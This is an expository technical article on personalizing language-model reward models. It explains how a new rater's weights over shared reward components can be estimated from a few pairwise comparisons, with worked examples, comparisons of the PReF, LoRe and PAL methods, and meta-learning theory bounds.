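# Estimating a new rater's reward weights from a few comparisons

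## What has to be learned about a new rater?

Companies that build language models usually tune them with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, higher for better responses. The network learns from raters, who compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every rater, while a personalized one scores it separately for each. Personalizing the scores is manageable for raters who helped train the model but much harder for a rater who joins later.

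Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, both want help declining a wedding invitation. One response is three casual lines, and the other is a long formal letter. Ana picks the casual lines and Ben picks the letter. Then a third rater, Chloe, signs up, and nobody knows anything about her. She might answer ten or twenty questions before she loses patience. The system has to use those answers to predict what she will prefer on prompts that none of the three has seen.

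### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Each labeled choice is a comparison: a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and which of them the rater preferred. Raters don't give scores, so the scores have to come from a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea in 1929 to rank chess players.) It assumes that the probability of preferring y depends only on the difference in reward:

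P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal reward, the rater is equally likely to pick either. With a reward difference of 1, the rater picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so we can learn only reward differences from choices. Even at a difference of 2, the model predicts that a rater will pick the response they like less about one time in eight, so any single comparison is weak evidence. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

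If we pool Ana's choice with Ben's, the best single reward gives both responses the same score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same case, with one user who wants formal answers and one who wants casual ones, and point out that the average satisfies neither.

Collecting data from more people doesn't help when they disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer the first response and 49% the second. A system that can't tell people apart can either always give the majority's favorite, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or alternate between the responses in proportion to the votes, which leaves everyone unhappy about half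 the time.

They turn this into a small game in which a player picks one of two responses and scores if a randomly drawn rater prefers it. Let z(h) be the probability that rater h prefers y. A player who chooses before seeing the rater can expect to score with probability at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A player who sees the rater first can expect E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller. If everyone in the 51–49 crowd follows their own taste 80% of the time, the first player scores at most 50.6% of the time and the second can score 80% of the time.

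That gap is an upper limit, though, because the second player already knows the rater's taste, whereas Chloe's is exactly what has to be learned. The gap also disappears when people agree. Barreto and colleagues show that a reward model that allows for individual differences may then need more data to reach the same error as one that doesn't.

### Why not train a separate reward model for each person?

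Training a reward model on Chloe's comparisons alone would take far too many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of several sizes on varying amounts of data, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models did barely better than chance, and the larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as the small ones to get past that threshold.

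In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tried the one-model-per-person approach and needed more than 500 comparisons from a single simulated rater to reach full performance. The gap between the two figures probably means little, because they come from different models and tasks, but both are more questions than Chloe would answer.

Past the threshold, adding comparisons brings slow progress. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the improvement a reward model can deliver grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if nothing else limits it. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the improvement by about 1.4.

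Their theory treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, so a choice between two responses carries no information about a third response that nobody has compared. Personalization from ten answers needs the reverse: Chloe's choice about the wedding letter has to count as evidence about her taste in cover letters and recipes. (The networks in their experiments could generalize in this way, and they still followed the same slow curve.)

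### Shared components, individual weights

The way around this is to assume that people judge responses on the same qualities and differ in how much they care about each. All raters share K scoring functions φ₁, …, φ_K, the reward components. Rater h has K numbers of their own, the weights w_h, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hK φ_K(x, y)

Suppose K = 2, with one component for formality and one for length, and the formal letter scores 1.5 higher than the casual lines on formality and 1 higher on length. If Ben's weights are (1, 0.5), the letter's reward is higher by 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2, and he picks it 88% of the time. If Ana's weights are (−1, −0.5), she picks it 12% of the time. Doubling both of Ben's weights keeps their direction the same but raises his 88% to 98%, so the overall size of the weights describes how consistent a rater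 is.

Chloe sees the same pair and picks the letter. Ben's weights would explain that, but so would (2, −1), the weights of someone who loves formality and dislikes long answers, because 1.5 × 2 − 1 is also 2. A second pair could help distinguish the two, for instance two equally formal responses, one of them longer by 1. She would pick the longer one 62% of the time under Ben's weights and 27% of the time under the other weights. If she does pick it, Ben's weights become about 2.3 times as plausible relative to the alternative, which is not enough to tell which weights are hers. The ambiguity gets worse in real systems, which use more than two components. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters with 13 features and found that a handful of answers predicts them poorly, which they explain by the many combinations of likes and dislikes that fit the same few choices.

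Still, K unknowns are few compared with the parameters of a full reward model. Barreto and colleagues compute their components with a language model of 2 billion parameters and use 32 components in most of their comparisons. Once they freeze the network, they fit only 32 weights for each new person, using ordinary logistic regression. Shenfeld and colleagues use six or eight components.

The network learns the components from the raters' choices, so nobody has to specify them in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main axes their network had found. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits the researchers had given their simulated raters.

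All of this assumes that a few components are enough. Shenfeld and colleagues support this assumption by citing psychological research that reduces musical taste to five factors, which is at best suggestive about taste in chatbot answers. They also varied the number of components, K, with 40 answers per rater and saw little gain beyond six, but those raters were language models playing the part of people. More components can describe a person in more detail, but they also leave more numbers to estimate from the same few answers.

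The weights have meaning only relative to the components they belong to. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that mixing the components with any invertible K × K matrix and applying the inverse to everyone's weights leaves the rewards exactly the same. Two training runs could therefore produce quite different weights for Ben and predict the same choices. The data can determine his reward function, but a sentence like "Ben puts 0.5 on length" only makes sense for one particular frozen set of components.

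### Seen and unseen raters

Learning happens in two stages, which Barreto and colleagues call training and adaptation. Training uses many comparisons from seen raters, such as Ana and Ben, to fit the components and all those raters' weights jointly. Adaptation keeps the components fixed and uses a few comparisons from an unseen rater, such as Chloe, to estimate only her weights.

Training needs a label for who made each choice, which ordinary preference data can do without. An anonymous ID is enough. These labels seem to matter. In simulations, Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without IDs, and refitted its last layer to each new rater. This gained almost nothing over not adapting at all. A network trained only to predict the average opinion apparently doesn't keep the features on which people differ.

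Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user generalization, which is predicting the choices of a seen rater such as Ben on new prompts, from inter-user generalization, which is predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including a new rater such as Chloe. A method can do well at the first and fail at the second. For example, a network with too many components can in effect learn a separate reward model for each seen rater, which doesn't help it predict Chloe's choices.

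The components can also miss something she cares about. If she mostly wants jokes, but humor didn't affect the choices of any rater in the training data, nothing in training would have led to a humor component, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing component.

So it helps to check which kind of accuracy a paper reports. Barreto and colleagues note that variational preference learning, an earlier method that many later papers compare against, was originally evaluated on the same four simulated raters used to train it. Shenfeld and colleagues use a stricter final test set, with no raters or prompts from training. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy separately for seen and unseen raters.

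### Older versions of the problem

This problem arose in recommender systems long before it arose in language models. Users' scores for items, such as films, can be arranged in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. Almost all the cells are empty. The usual way to fill them is to assume that the matrix has low rank r, meaning that every row is a weighted combination of the same r rows. Those r rows are the components, and the coefficients in each combination are that user's weights.

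Collaborative ranking does this with comparisons in place of star ratings. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Lu and Negahban, 2014) gave the first theoretical analysis of such a method, with a Bradley–Terry model for each user. It showed that the number of comparisons needed to recover the matrix is of the same order as the number of ratings needed, even though comparisons reveal only differences.

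*Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) shows that modeling users together can take far fewer comparisons per user than modeling each one alone. With d₁ users, d₂ items and preferences of rank r, about r(1 + d₂/d₁) log²(d₁ + d₂) comparisons per user are enough when the users share structure, compared with about r d₂ log d₂ when the system models each user alone. For 10,000 users, 10,000 items and rank 5, the formulas give roughly 1,000 and 460,000. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures illustrate how large the difference can be but aren't usable estimates.

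The fast algorithm of Park and colleagues alternates between fitting the items' numbers with the users' held fixed and fitting the users' numbers with the items' held fixed. In the second step, each user is a separate small problem with r unknowns. The adaptation stage described above is this second step, run once for a new user.

Chloe is new, so she has no row in the matrix, and the system has no ratings from which to predict her preferences. This is the cold-start problem. It also affects new items, since a film that nobody has rated has an empty column. Recommenders typically recommend popular items or ask newcomers a few questions.

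The problem of new items is much worse with language models, because nearly every response is a new item. Bose and colleagues point out that the number of possible columns is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length, and vocabularies have 32,000 tokens or more. A matrix that large can't be stored, so they replace the shared rows with a network that computes the K component scores for any text it receives. The remaining problem is how to handle a new person.

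Researchers in marketing and econometrics have studied the same problem using choice surveys. A market researcher shows respondents a few phones that differ in price, screen and battery and asks which they would buy; a transport economist asks commuters to choose between the car and the train. Analysts then fit a logistic model, much like Bradley–Terry, in which each respondent has their own weights on the attributes. A dozen answers are too few to estimate those weights well, so analysts also estimate how weights vary across the whole sample and use that to make each person's estimate more stable. Survey designers have a big advantage because they choose the attributes themselves and know what each one means, whereas the features φ in a reward model are estimated from other people's choices.

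### Three proposals in the spring of 2025

Three groups brought the linear design to language models at almost the same time. Barreto and colleagues published the reward-feature model in March 2025 and describe the other two proposals as concurrent with their own. They focus on how error depends on the number of raters and the number of comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues published PReF the same month, with more attention to stable training and to choosing informative questions for the new rater. Bose and colleagues followed in April with LoRe and extensive experiments. Papers still use different names for the components ("reward features", "base functions" and "reward basis"), but Lee and colleagues now call the whole approach reward factorization.

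The reward-feature model and PReF let Chloe's weights take any sign, while LoRe requires them to be non-negative and sum to one. Under LoRe, Ana can't have a negative weight on formality, so the network needs a separate component for casualness to represent her. Eldagla and colleagues show that one component with signed weights covers the same tastes as two opposite components with non-negative weights, and both versions reached 89% accuracy in their synthetic test. LoRe therefore needs extra components wherever people want opposite things.

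## How are the weights computed from a few comparisons?

With the components frozen, finding Chloe's weights is a small and old statistical problem. Each time she answers a question, the system passes both responses through the network, gets K component scores for each, and subtracts one list from the other:

d = φ(x, chosen response) − φ(x, rejected response)

The rater's reward is a weighted sum of component scores, so the reward of the response she chose minus that of the other is w · d, where w contains her weights and d contains the differences in component scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of her choice is σ(w · d). Once the K numbers in d have been computed for each comparison, the prompt, the two texts and the large network are no longer needed, and the only unknown is w.

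### Logistic regression on score differences

After n comparisons with differences d₁, …, dₙ, the best-fitting weights are the ones that make all n answers jointly as probable as possible. Equivalently, they minimize the loss

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−w · dᵢ))

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers, except that it has no intercept. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of d and must turn a probability p into 1 − p. With a nonzero intercept, the two probabilities would no longer sum to 1.

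The gradient of the loss shows how each answer moves the weights:

∇L(w) = −Σᵢ σ(−w · dᵢ) dᵢ

The factor σ(−w · dᵢ) is the probability, under the current weights, of the answer Chloe didn't give, so it measures how surprising her answer was. A step against the gradient pulls w toward each dᵢ, and the pull is stronger for more surprising answers.

Each comparison also adds σ(w · dᵢ) σ(−w · dᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ to the matrix of second derivatives. This term never curves the loss downward, so the loss is convex and an optimizer can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. Barreto and colleagues give this as their first reason for preferring a weighted sum to a more flexible model. In their simulations, they tried fitting a small network with three or five hidden layers to each new rater. It did poorly with ten answers per rater, and they suggest this was probably because it had too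 many parameters.

Training the components has no such guarantee, because the components and the weights are both unknown and the loss depends on their product, which creates many local minima. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on the random starting point. They now start from a singular value decomposition of the table of raters' answers, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a matrix, and they penalize large weights. Without the decomposition, results varied much more from run to run, especially for new raters. Convexity therefore guarantees Chloe the best weights only for the components she is given, and those components may be poor.

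### Three answers from Chloe

Take K = 2 again, with one component for formality and one for length, and suppose Chloe has answered three questions:

- She picked a response that was more formal by 1 and equally long, so d₁ = (1, 0).
- She picked a response that was more formal by 1 and shorter by 1, so d₂ = (1, −1).
- She picked a response that was more formal by 0.5 and longer by 1, so d₃ = (0.5, 1).

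Chloe chose the more formal response every time, so the weights (1, 0) predict all three answers, and the weights (10, 0) predict them with more confidence. The loss is 2.08 at (0, 0), 1.10 at (1, 0) and 0.007 at (10, 0). It keeps falling toward zero as the first weight grows, so no finite weights minimize it. Taken literally, this means that Chloe cares infinitely about formality and will never pick a less formal response.

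The three answers don't determine even the direction of the weight vector. Any weights with w₁ positive and w₂ between −½w₁ and w₁ predict all three correctly, so Chloe could either like or dislike long responses.

A perfect fit is also possible in larger examples. If there are at least as many components as comparisons, and none of the differences is a linear combination of the others, some weights will fit every answer perfectly, even if Chloe flipped a coin each time. Barreto and colleagues use 32 components and, in some tests, ten answers per rater, so a perfect fit there is not evidence that the weights capture the rater's preferences.

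The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights:

L(w) + (β/2) ‖w‖²

The penalty corresponds to a Bayesian prior in which each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/β. Minimizing this sum gives the most probable weights given this prior and Chloe's answers. With β = 1 the prior is standard normal, so each weight has a 68% chance of lying between −1 and 1 before Chloe answers anything.

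Setting the gradient to zero gives a formula that is easy to check by hand:

w = (1/β) Σᵢ σ(−w · dᵢ) dᵢ

The best weights are a sum of the differences, each multiplied by one minus the probability of the rater's answer under those weights. For β = 1, the solution is w = (0.818, 0.064). The multipliers are then 0.306, 0.320 and 0.384, and the sum reproduces the weights: 0.306 + 0.320 + 0.5 × 0.384 = 0.818 and −0.320 + 0.384 = 0.064.

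So the estimate is finite now, but how much has the system learned? The second derivatives answer that, at least roughly. At the solution, with the penalty included, they form the matrix

H = [1.489, −0.099; −0.099, 1.454]

If we approximate the posterior with a normal distribution, the covariance matrix is the inverse of H. The standard deviations are 0.82 for formality and 0.83 for length, down from 1 before any questions. The probability that Chloe likes formality at all has risen from 50% to 84%, and the probability that she likes length is 53%.

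From three answers, the system has learned something about one weight and almost nothing about the other. If every question were like the first, it would take about 14 answers to reduce the standard deviation of the formality weight to 0.5. With pairs that differed by 2 in formality, it would take only five or six. Because the choice of questions makes such a difference, it has its own section.

The linear model can provide a measure of how reliable a rater's weights are. The matrix H gives a rough error bar with very little extra computation, and PReF already computes H to pick its next question. Most existing factorization methods don't use the weights this way, so Lee and colleagues' objection that these methods reduce each rater to a single point, with no measure of its reliability, is a fair description of most of them.

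### How strong should the penalty be?

With so few answers, the estimated weights depend heavily on the penalty. The only regularization weight that Shenfeld and colleagues list for PReF is 0.02. If β = 0.02 in the formula above, the same three answers give w = (4.07, 0.83), about five times as long as before. The predicted chance that Chloe picks a response that is more formal by 1 rises from 69% to 98%, which is more confidence than three answers can justify.

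(Anyone implementing PReF should note that the published formula adds the penalty to a log-likelihood that is to be maximized, which would reward enormous weights. The second-derivative matrix printed just after it has the correct sign.)

A method can be very overconfident and still score well in the results tables. Held-out accuracy checks only whether w · d is positive, and the weights (1, 0) and (10, 0) give w · d the same sign for every pair. The size of the weights matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide whether the estimate is certain enough to stop asking questions.

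### What the methods allow the weights to be

Barreto and colleagues define the reward-feature model's adaptation loss without the penalty that PReF adds. When some weights fit every answer, this loss has no minimum, so the computed weights depend on when the optimizer stops.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately stop early in *One Adapts to Any*. They also leave the weights unconstrained, but they start from a point learned from earlier raters and take only a few gradient steps. If the weights started at zero, one step of size α on Chloe's three answers would move them to α × (1.25, 0), so a small step keeps the estimate small, much as a penalty would. We consider later whether earlier raters can supply a better starting point than zero.

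LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so Chloe's have the form (a, 1 − a). The loss is lowest at a = 1, which makes the estimate (1, 0). The constraint keeps the weights from growing without limit, but the estimate gives length no weight on the basis of only three answers. In practice, LoRe computes its weights with a softmax, a function that turns any K numbers into K positive numbers that sum to one. A softmax can approach (1, 0) but never reach it, so the optimizer keeps pushing the underlying numbers further apart for as long as it runs.

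Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different picture of taste. In a weighted sum, more of a good thing is always better: a rater with a positive weight on length prefers 2,000 words to 500 and 20,000 to 2,000. In PAL each rater has an ideal point, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point:

r_h(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_h)‖²

Here f is a learned map into a space where distance reflects dissimilarity. The ideal point a_h is a weighted average of K prototype points that all raters share, which keeps the number of unknowns small. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one.

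If only length matters, measured in hundreds of words, and Chloe's ideal is a, then her reward for 300 words minus her reward for 500 is (5 − a)² − (3 − a)² = 16 − 4a. The a² terms cancel, leaving a constant plus a multiple of a. Chen and colleagues show that whenever f is linear, the difference in reward is linear in the rater's weights, plus an offset that is the same for every rater. Fitting a new rater's weights is then logistic regression with a known offset, which is still convex. When f is a neural network, as in most of their experiments with this version, the problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex.

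PAL has a second version, PAL-B, in which each prototype is a function of the prompt and the reward is an inner product. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of the weighted sum used in LoRe.

| Method | Proposed by | Allowed weights | Estimate from Chloe's three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Barreto and colleagues | Any real numbers | None; grows without limit |
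| PReF | Shenfeld and colleagues | Any real numbers, with a penalty on size | (0.82, 0.06) if β = 1; (4.07, 0.83) if β = 0.02 |
| LoRe | Bose and colleagues | Non-negative, summing to one | (1, 0) |
| PAL | Chen and colleagues | Non-negative, summing to one, over prototypes | Depends on the prototypes |

### What non-negative weights can't express

When K = 1, the single weight must equal one because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so every rater gets the same reward function. Dropping the sum-to-one rule would let raters differ in how consistent they are, but Ana and Ben would still have to agree on which response is better.

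Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated raters who all judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two raters preferred different responses. With one component, LoRe scored 51%, which is about chance, while signed weights scored 89%.

However, this population is an easy case for signed weights. If a plus or minus sign on one axis predicts 89% of choices, most of the disagreement must be along that axis.

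The handicap shrinks with more components. In principle, LoRe needs only one more component than the number of axes people disagree on. For two axes, three components can form a triangle around the point of zero reward, and a weighted average of the corners can then point in any direction. So beyond very small K, the sign rule by itself shouldn't reduce accuracy much, provided that training produces such an arrangement.

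Averages also can't leave the region between the things averaged, and adding components doesn't automatically fix this. If PAL's prototypes for length are 100 and 500 words and Chloe wants 800, the closest the model can get is 500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to new raters outside this region. LoRe has the same limit, so a new rater whose tastes are stronger or stranger than the combined components allow ends up on the boundary. Signed weights can extrapolate beyond the seen raters along any existing component, which can help or hurt.

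### What the comparisons can determine

As already noted, an invertible change of components leaves every reward the same, so no amount of data identifies the individual weights. If R is the matrix of the change, then φ′ = Rφ, w′ = (R⁻¹)ᵀw, and

w′ · φ′ = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w · φ

For instance, a second training run might produce the components "formality plus length" and "formality minus length". Ben's preferences would be the same, but his weights would change from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), because 0.75 × (formality + length) + 0.25 × (formality − length) equals formality + 0.5 × length.

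The reward function is the same for every choice of R. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only quantities that don't depend on R, such as the direction in the network's embedding space along which a rater's reward increases. They warn that the similarity between a single raw component and a concept such as "confidence" can take any value, depending on R.

Even the reward function is determined only up to a constant for each prompt, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Chloe's answers can show which of two responses she prefers, but not whether she likes either one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a harder case, where the model learns both a mean reward and a spread for each response, and comparisons alone can't determine either. It adds judgments of single responses against fixed thresholds and proves that two thresholds are enough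 to determine both.

Allowing signed weights loses identifiability, as Eldagla and colleagues note, but requiring non-negative weights doesn't fully restore it. Suppose LoRe has two opposite components, v and −v, and every rater's weight on v is between 0.3 and 0.7. Halving both components and spreading the weights out to between 0.1 and 0.9 gives every rater exactly the same reward.

With few answers, the choice of coordinates affects the estimated taste as well as how easy the weights are to interpret, because the penalty on ‖w‖² depends on the coordinates. Suppose another training run had produced a length component ten times as large. With β = 1, Chloe's three answers would now give a length weight of 0.020, which is 0.20 in the old units, where the first run gave 0.06. Her answers and the set of tastes the model can express are the same in both runs, but with the larger component, the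 same taste for length needs a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty.

Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the size of the resulting reward direction, which is the same in any coordinates. (They also penalize a rater's departure from the population weights, where PReF penalizes distance from zero.)

### How many components?

Each extra component adds a weight to estimate, and a few answers provide little information for estimating them. An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, and halving the standard deviation of one weight takes roughly one bit. So at best, ten answers can halve the standard deviations of ten weights. Real answers carry far less information because they are noisy and partly predictable. Chloe's three answers carried about half a bit in total. In PAL's theory, the number of answers needed also grows in proportion to K, as the next section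 explains.

Using too few components can greatly reduce accuracy when people want opposite things. Chen and colleagues used a set of summary comparisons relabeled so that a majority of ten workers preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. The larger PAL-B model scored 60% with one prototype and 93% with two. In another test with planted personas, such as an interest in art or in mathematics, accuracy rose toward 100% as K, the number of prototypes, approached the number of personas, given enough raters and answers.

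Without planted groups, there is no known correct number of components, K. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six components with 40 answers per rater. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people, and added choices by language models playing those people. The singular values of the table of answers, which measure how much of the variation each successive pattern explains, also flattened out at about six. If that match holds elsewhere, developers could choose K from the training data without running an adaptation experiment for every candidate.

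In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, the model needed at least 32 components to stay accurate across populations with very mixed tastes, even though only 13 traits drove the raters' choices. The two results don't really conflict, because Barreto's raters liked or disliked each trait independently, so their tastes had no simpler structure that six components could capture. Language models playing people from short profiles may well differ in only a few ways. The best number of components, K, depends on the population as much as on the method, and neither population consisted of real people making their own choices.

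Barreto and colleagues found that 30 answers were enough for good predictions, even with 32 weights to estimate, because predicting choices doesn't require knowing every weight. As its formula shows, the penalized estimate is always a sum of the observed differences, so it stays at zero in any direction in which the pairs of responses shown to Chloe didn't differ. If ordinary pairs rarely differ in those directions either, the missing information has little effect on predictions. It has a large effect if Chloe's first questions are all about recipes, her next one is about a cover letter, and the two kinds of text vary in different ways.

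Bose and colleagues choose K by cross-validation, trying values from 2 to 50 and keeping the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. This is sensible, but the best K may depend on whose comparisons are held out. In one of their experiments, the seen raters had 45 answers each and the unseen raters had nine, and a K that works well with 45 answers could easily be too large for nine.

The harm from extra components depends on how they are constrained. Eldagla and colleagues fitted data from 200 real raters, most of whom had a couple of hundred comparisons, using between 1 and 20 components (K). Their method, with penalties tuned on validation data, beat the pretrained reward model by 3 percentage points at every K, so adding components made no difference. LoRe roughly tied with the pretrained model at K = 1 and fell about 3 points below it from K = 5 upward. It correctly predicted 99.5%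 of the comparisons it had trained on and 61% of the rest.

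## How many comparisons and how many earlier raters does theory require?

The calculations so far took the components as given, but a network has to learn them, and its mistakes affect the estimate of Chloe's weights however carefully she answers. Learning theorists studied this problem, under names such as transfer learning and learning to learn, well before anyone applied it to chatbots. They consider a learner that finds a representation shared by many related tasks and reuses it on a new task with little data. Here each rater is a task, the representation is the set of components, and Chloe is the new task.

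Papers use different letters for the same quantities. Besides K, the number of components, the bounds below use these:

- m is the number of seen raters, and n is the number of comparisons from each of them.
- n₀ is the number of adaptation comparisons from the new rater.
- d is the length of the embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. For a small language model, d is around 2,000.

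Most of the theorems treat each component as a weighted sum of the d embedding values, so learning K components means learning Kd numbers, or 12,000 when K = 6 and d = 2,000. The theorems bound the excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted model predicts a new rater's choices than the best model of the same kind would. Most leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how fast the excess loss shrinks as data grows but not how large it is.

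### The first guarantees

Baxter (2000) gave the first general analysis in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. He assumed that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed "environment", here the population of raters. Let A be the number of examples one task would need if the right features were already known, let B measure the complexity of the features the network could learn, and let m be the number of tasks. Baxter showed that about B tasks, with about A + B/m examples each, are enough to find features that also work on new tasks.

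If we use parameter counts as a crude measure of complexity, A is 6 and B is 12,000. A single rater would then need about 12,000 comparisons, while 1,000 raters who share components would need about 18 each. But those 18 comparisons only cover predictions for the raters already seen. The guarantee for Chloe also requires something like 12,000 raters.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, made the two sources of error explicit. One of their examples is close to our problem: each task is to predict on which side of a plane a point falls, with no noise. That describes a rater who always picks the response with the higher reward. If the comparisons point in all directions equally, the share of a new rater's choices that the model gets wrong, on average over new raters, is at most about

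√(5 × (K√(d/m) + √(K/n₀)))

plus a small term that vanishes as m grows. The first part inside the brackets is the cost of learning the components, and the second is the cost of estimating K weights from n₀ answers.

The bound is very loose. With K = 6 and infinitely many earlier raters, it guarantees predictions better than a coin flip only after the new rater has answered about 2,400 questions. The published formula has 2.5 in place of 5, apparently because of a slip in the last step, and would give about 600. Barreto and colleagues got good predictions from 30 answers in simulation, so these bounds are not a practical guide to how much data to collect.

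The first part does not depend on n, the number of comparisons per seen rater, so in this analysis the component error shrinks only when more raters join. Maurer and colleagues explain why with an extreme case in which every task consists of one repeated example. Asking the same person the same question again adds nothing, so m raters provide only m pieces of information. The case is artificial, but it satisfies their assumptions, so no better rate is possible without assuming more.

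### When every comparison counts

In 2020, two groups each made stronger assumptions and got bounds in which all mn comparisons help to learn the components. They assumed that the rewards are exactly linear in K shared components and that the earlier raters' weights cover every direction. They also replaced choices with numerical scores, each equal to the rater's reward for an item plus random noise. They measured error as the squared difference between predicted and true reward.

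Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, give the cleanest separation of the two errors:

error on the new rater ≲ δ² + K/n₀

Here δ is the sine of the largest angle between the space spanned by the learned components and the space spanned by the true ones. Suppose the only true component is formality and the network has learned formality tilted by 10 degrees toward the use of exclamation marks. Then δ² is 0.03, however many answers Chloe gives. With K = 6 and 30 answers, the other term, which comes from the limited number of answers, is 0.2. The components would have to be off by about 27 degrees for δ² to be that large.

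For well-spread raters, their method gives δ² of about K²d/(mn), and they prove that no method can do better than about Kd/(mn). With K = 6 and d = 2,000, the seen raters would have to supply between 60,000 and 360,000 labels in total to bring δ² down to 0.2. Beating a model trained only on Chloe's 30 answers takes far fewer. The seen raters' labels have to outnumber hers by a factor much larger than K², so the total has to be well above 1,000. If the shared components are bad enough, though, using them is worse than starting from scratch.

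Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, reach a similar bound:

expected error on a random new rater ≲ σ² × (Kd / (c mn) + K/n₀)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and c, which we come to later, measures how well the seen raters' comparisons cover the new rater's. This is an average over new raters. For one particular rater the bound can be up to K times larger, and it includes a term K²/(cn) that extra raters don't reduce.

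Their theorem also requires n to be well above d. With d = 2,000, every seen rater would have to provide thousands of labels, which is enough to fit that rater's reward without data from the others. The method of Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan needs only a handful of labels per rater, provided there are at least on the order of Kd raters. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, so it can recover the components from the pooled data even when no rater has given enough answers to determine their own weights.

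### The seen raters have to differ in enough ways

Ana's weights on formality and length were (−1, −0.5) and Ben's were (1, 0.5). They disagree about everything, but their weights lie on one line. Suppose they are the only seen raters and each answers a million questions. The network can learn "formality plus half of length" perfectly, because it explains every choice they make. Nothing in the data separates formality from length, so any second component the network produces is arbitrary.

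If Chloe's weights are (2, −1), the learned component can't represent her. Its best approximation is about (1.2, 0.6), which gets her preference for formality roughly right but reverses her preference on length. Given two equally formal responses, the model would predict that she prefers the longer one, and more answers from her wouldn't fix that.

Theorists call the missing condition task diversity. In the linear case, they measure it by the smallest eigenvalue ν of the average of w wᵀ over the seen raters, where w is a rater's weight vector. For Ana and Ben, ν is zero. Adding a third rater, Dev, who cares only about length and has weights (0, 1), raises ν to 0.24 and gives the network data on both directions.

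One Dev among 99 copies of Ana and Ben gives a ν of only 0.008. With the same total number of labels, the bound on δ² from *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* is then almost 1,000 times larger than with the three raters. The bound is probably too pessimistic here, since Dev's share of the labels has fallen only from a third to a hundredth. The paper proves that some dependence on ν is unavoidable but leaves the exact dependence open.

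Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea beyond linear models. They call a set of tasks diverse if any representation that does well on average over those tasks must also do nearly as well on the worst new task. Developers can't verify diversity from the training data, because if no earlier rater has a particular taste, a model that omits it fits their choices just as well.

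### Choices carry less information than scores

Chloe makes choices rather than giving scores, so the two 2020 bounds on squared error don't transfer directly. The method in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* doesn't carry over at all. It computes the average of y² x xᵀ, where x is the input and y the score, and looks for the directions in which this matrix is largest. Scores vary more along directions that raters care about, so those directions stand out. If we code a choice as +1 or −1, y² is always 1. The matrix is then the average of x xᵀ, which would be the same if the raters had answered at random.

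*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* has a theorem for logistic regression, which is the right model. If x is the difference between the two responses' embeddings, the theorem's assumption about the labels is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. The bound is

excess loss ≲ (1/ν) × (√(dK²/(mn)) + √(K/n)) + √(K/n₀)

The new rater's part is √(K/n₀), instead of the K/n₀ in the squared-error bounds. Chloe has to answer four times as many questions to halve it, compared with twice as many to halve the corresponding term for the scores. The term √(K/n) appears because each additional seen rater brings K more weights to estimate, so adding raters doesn't shrink it.

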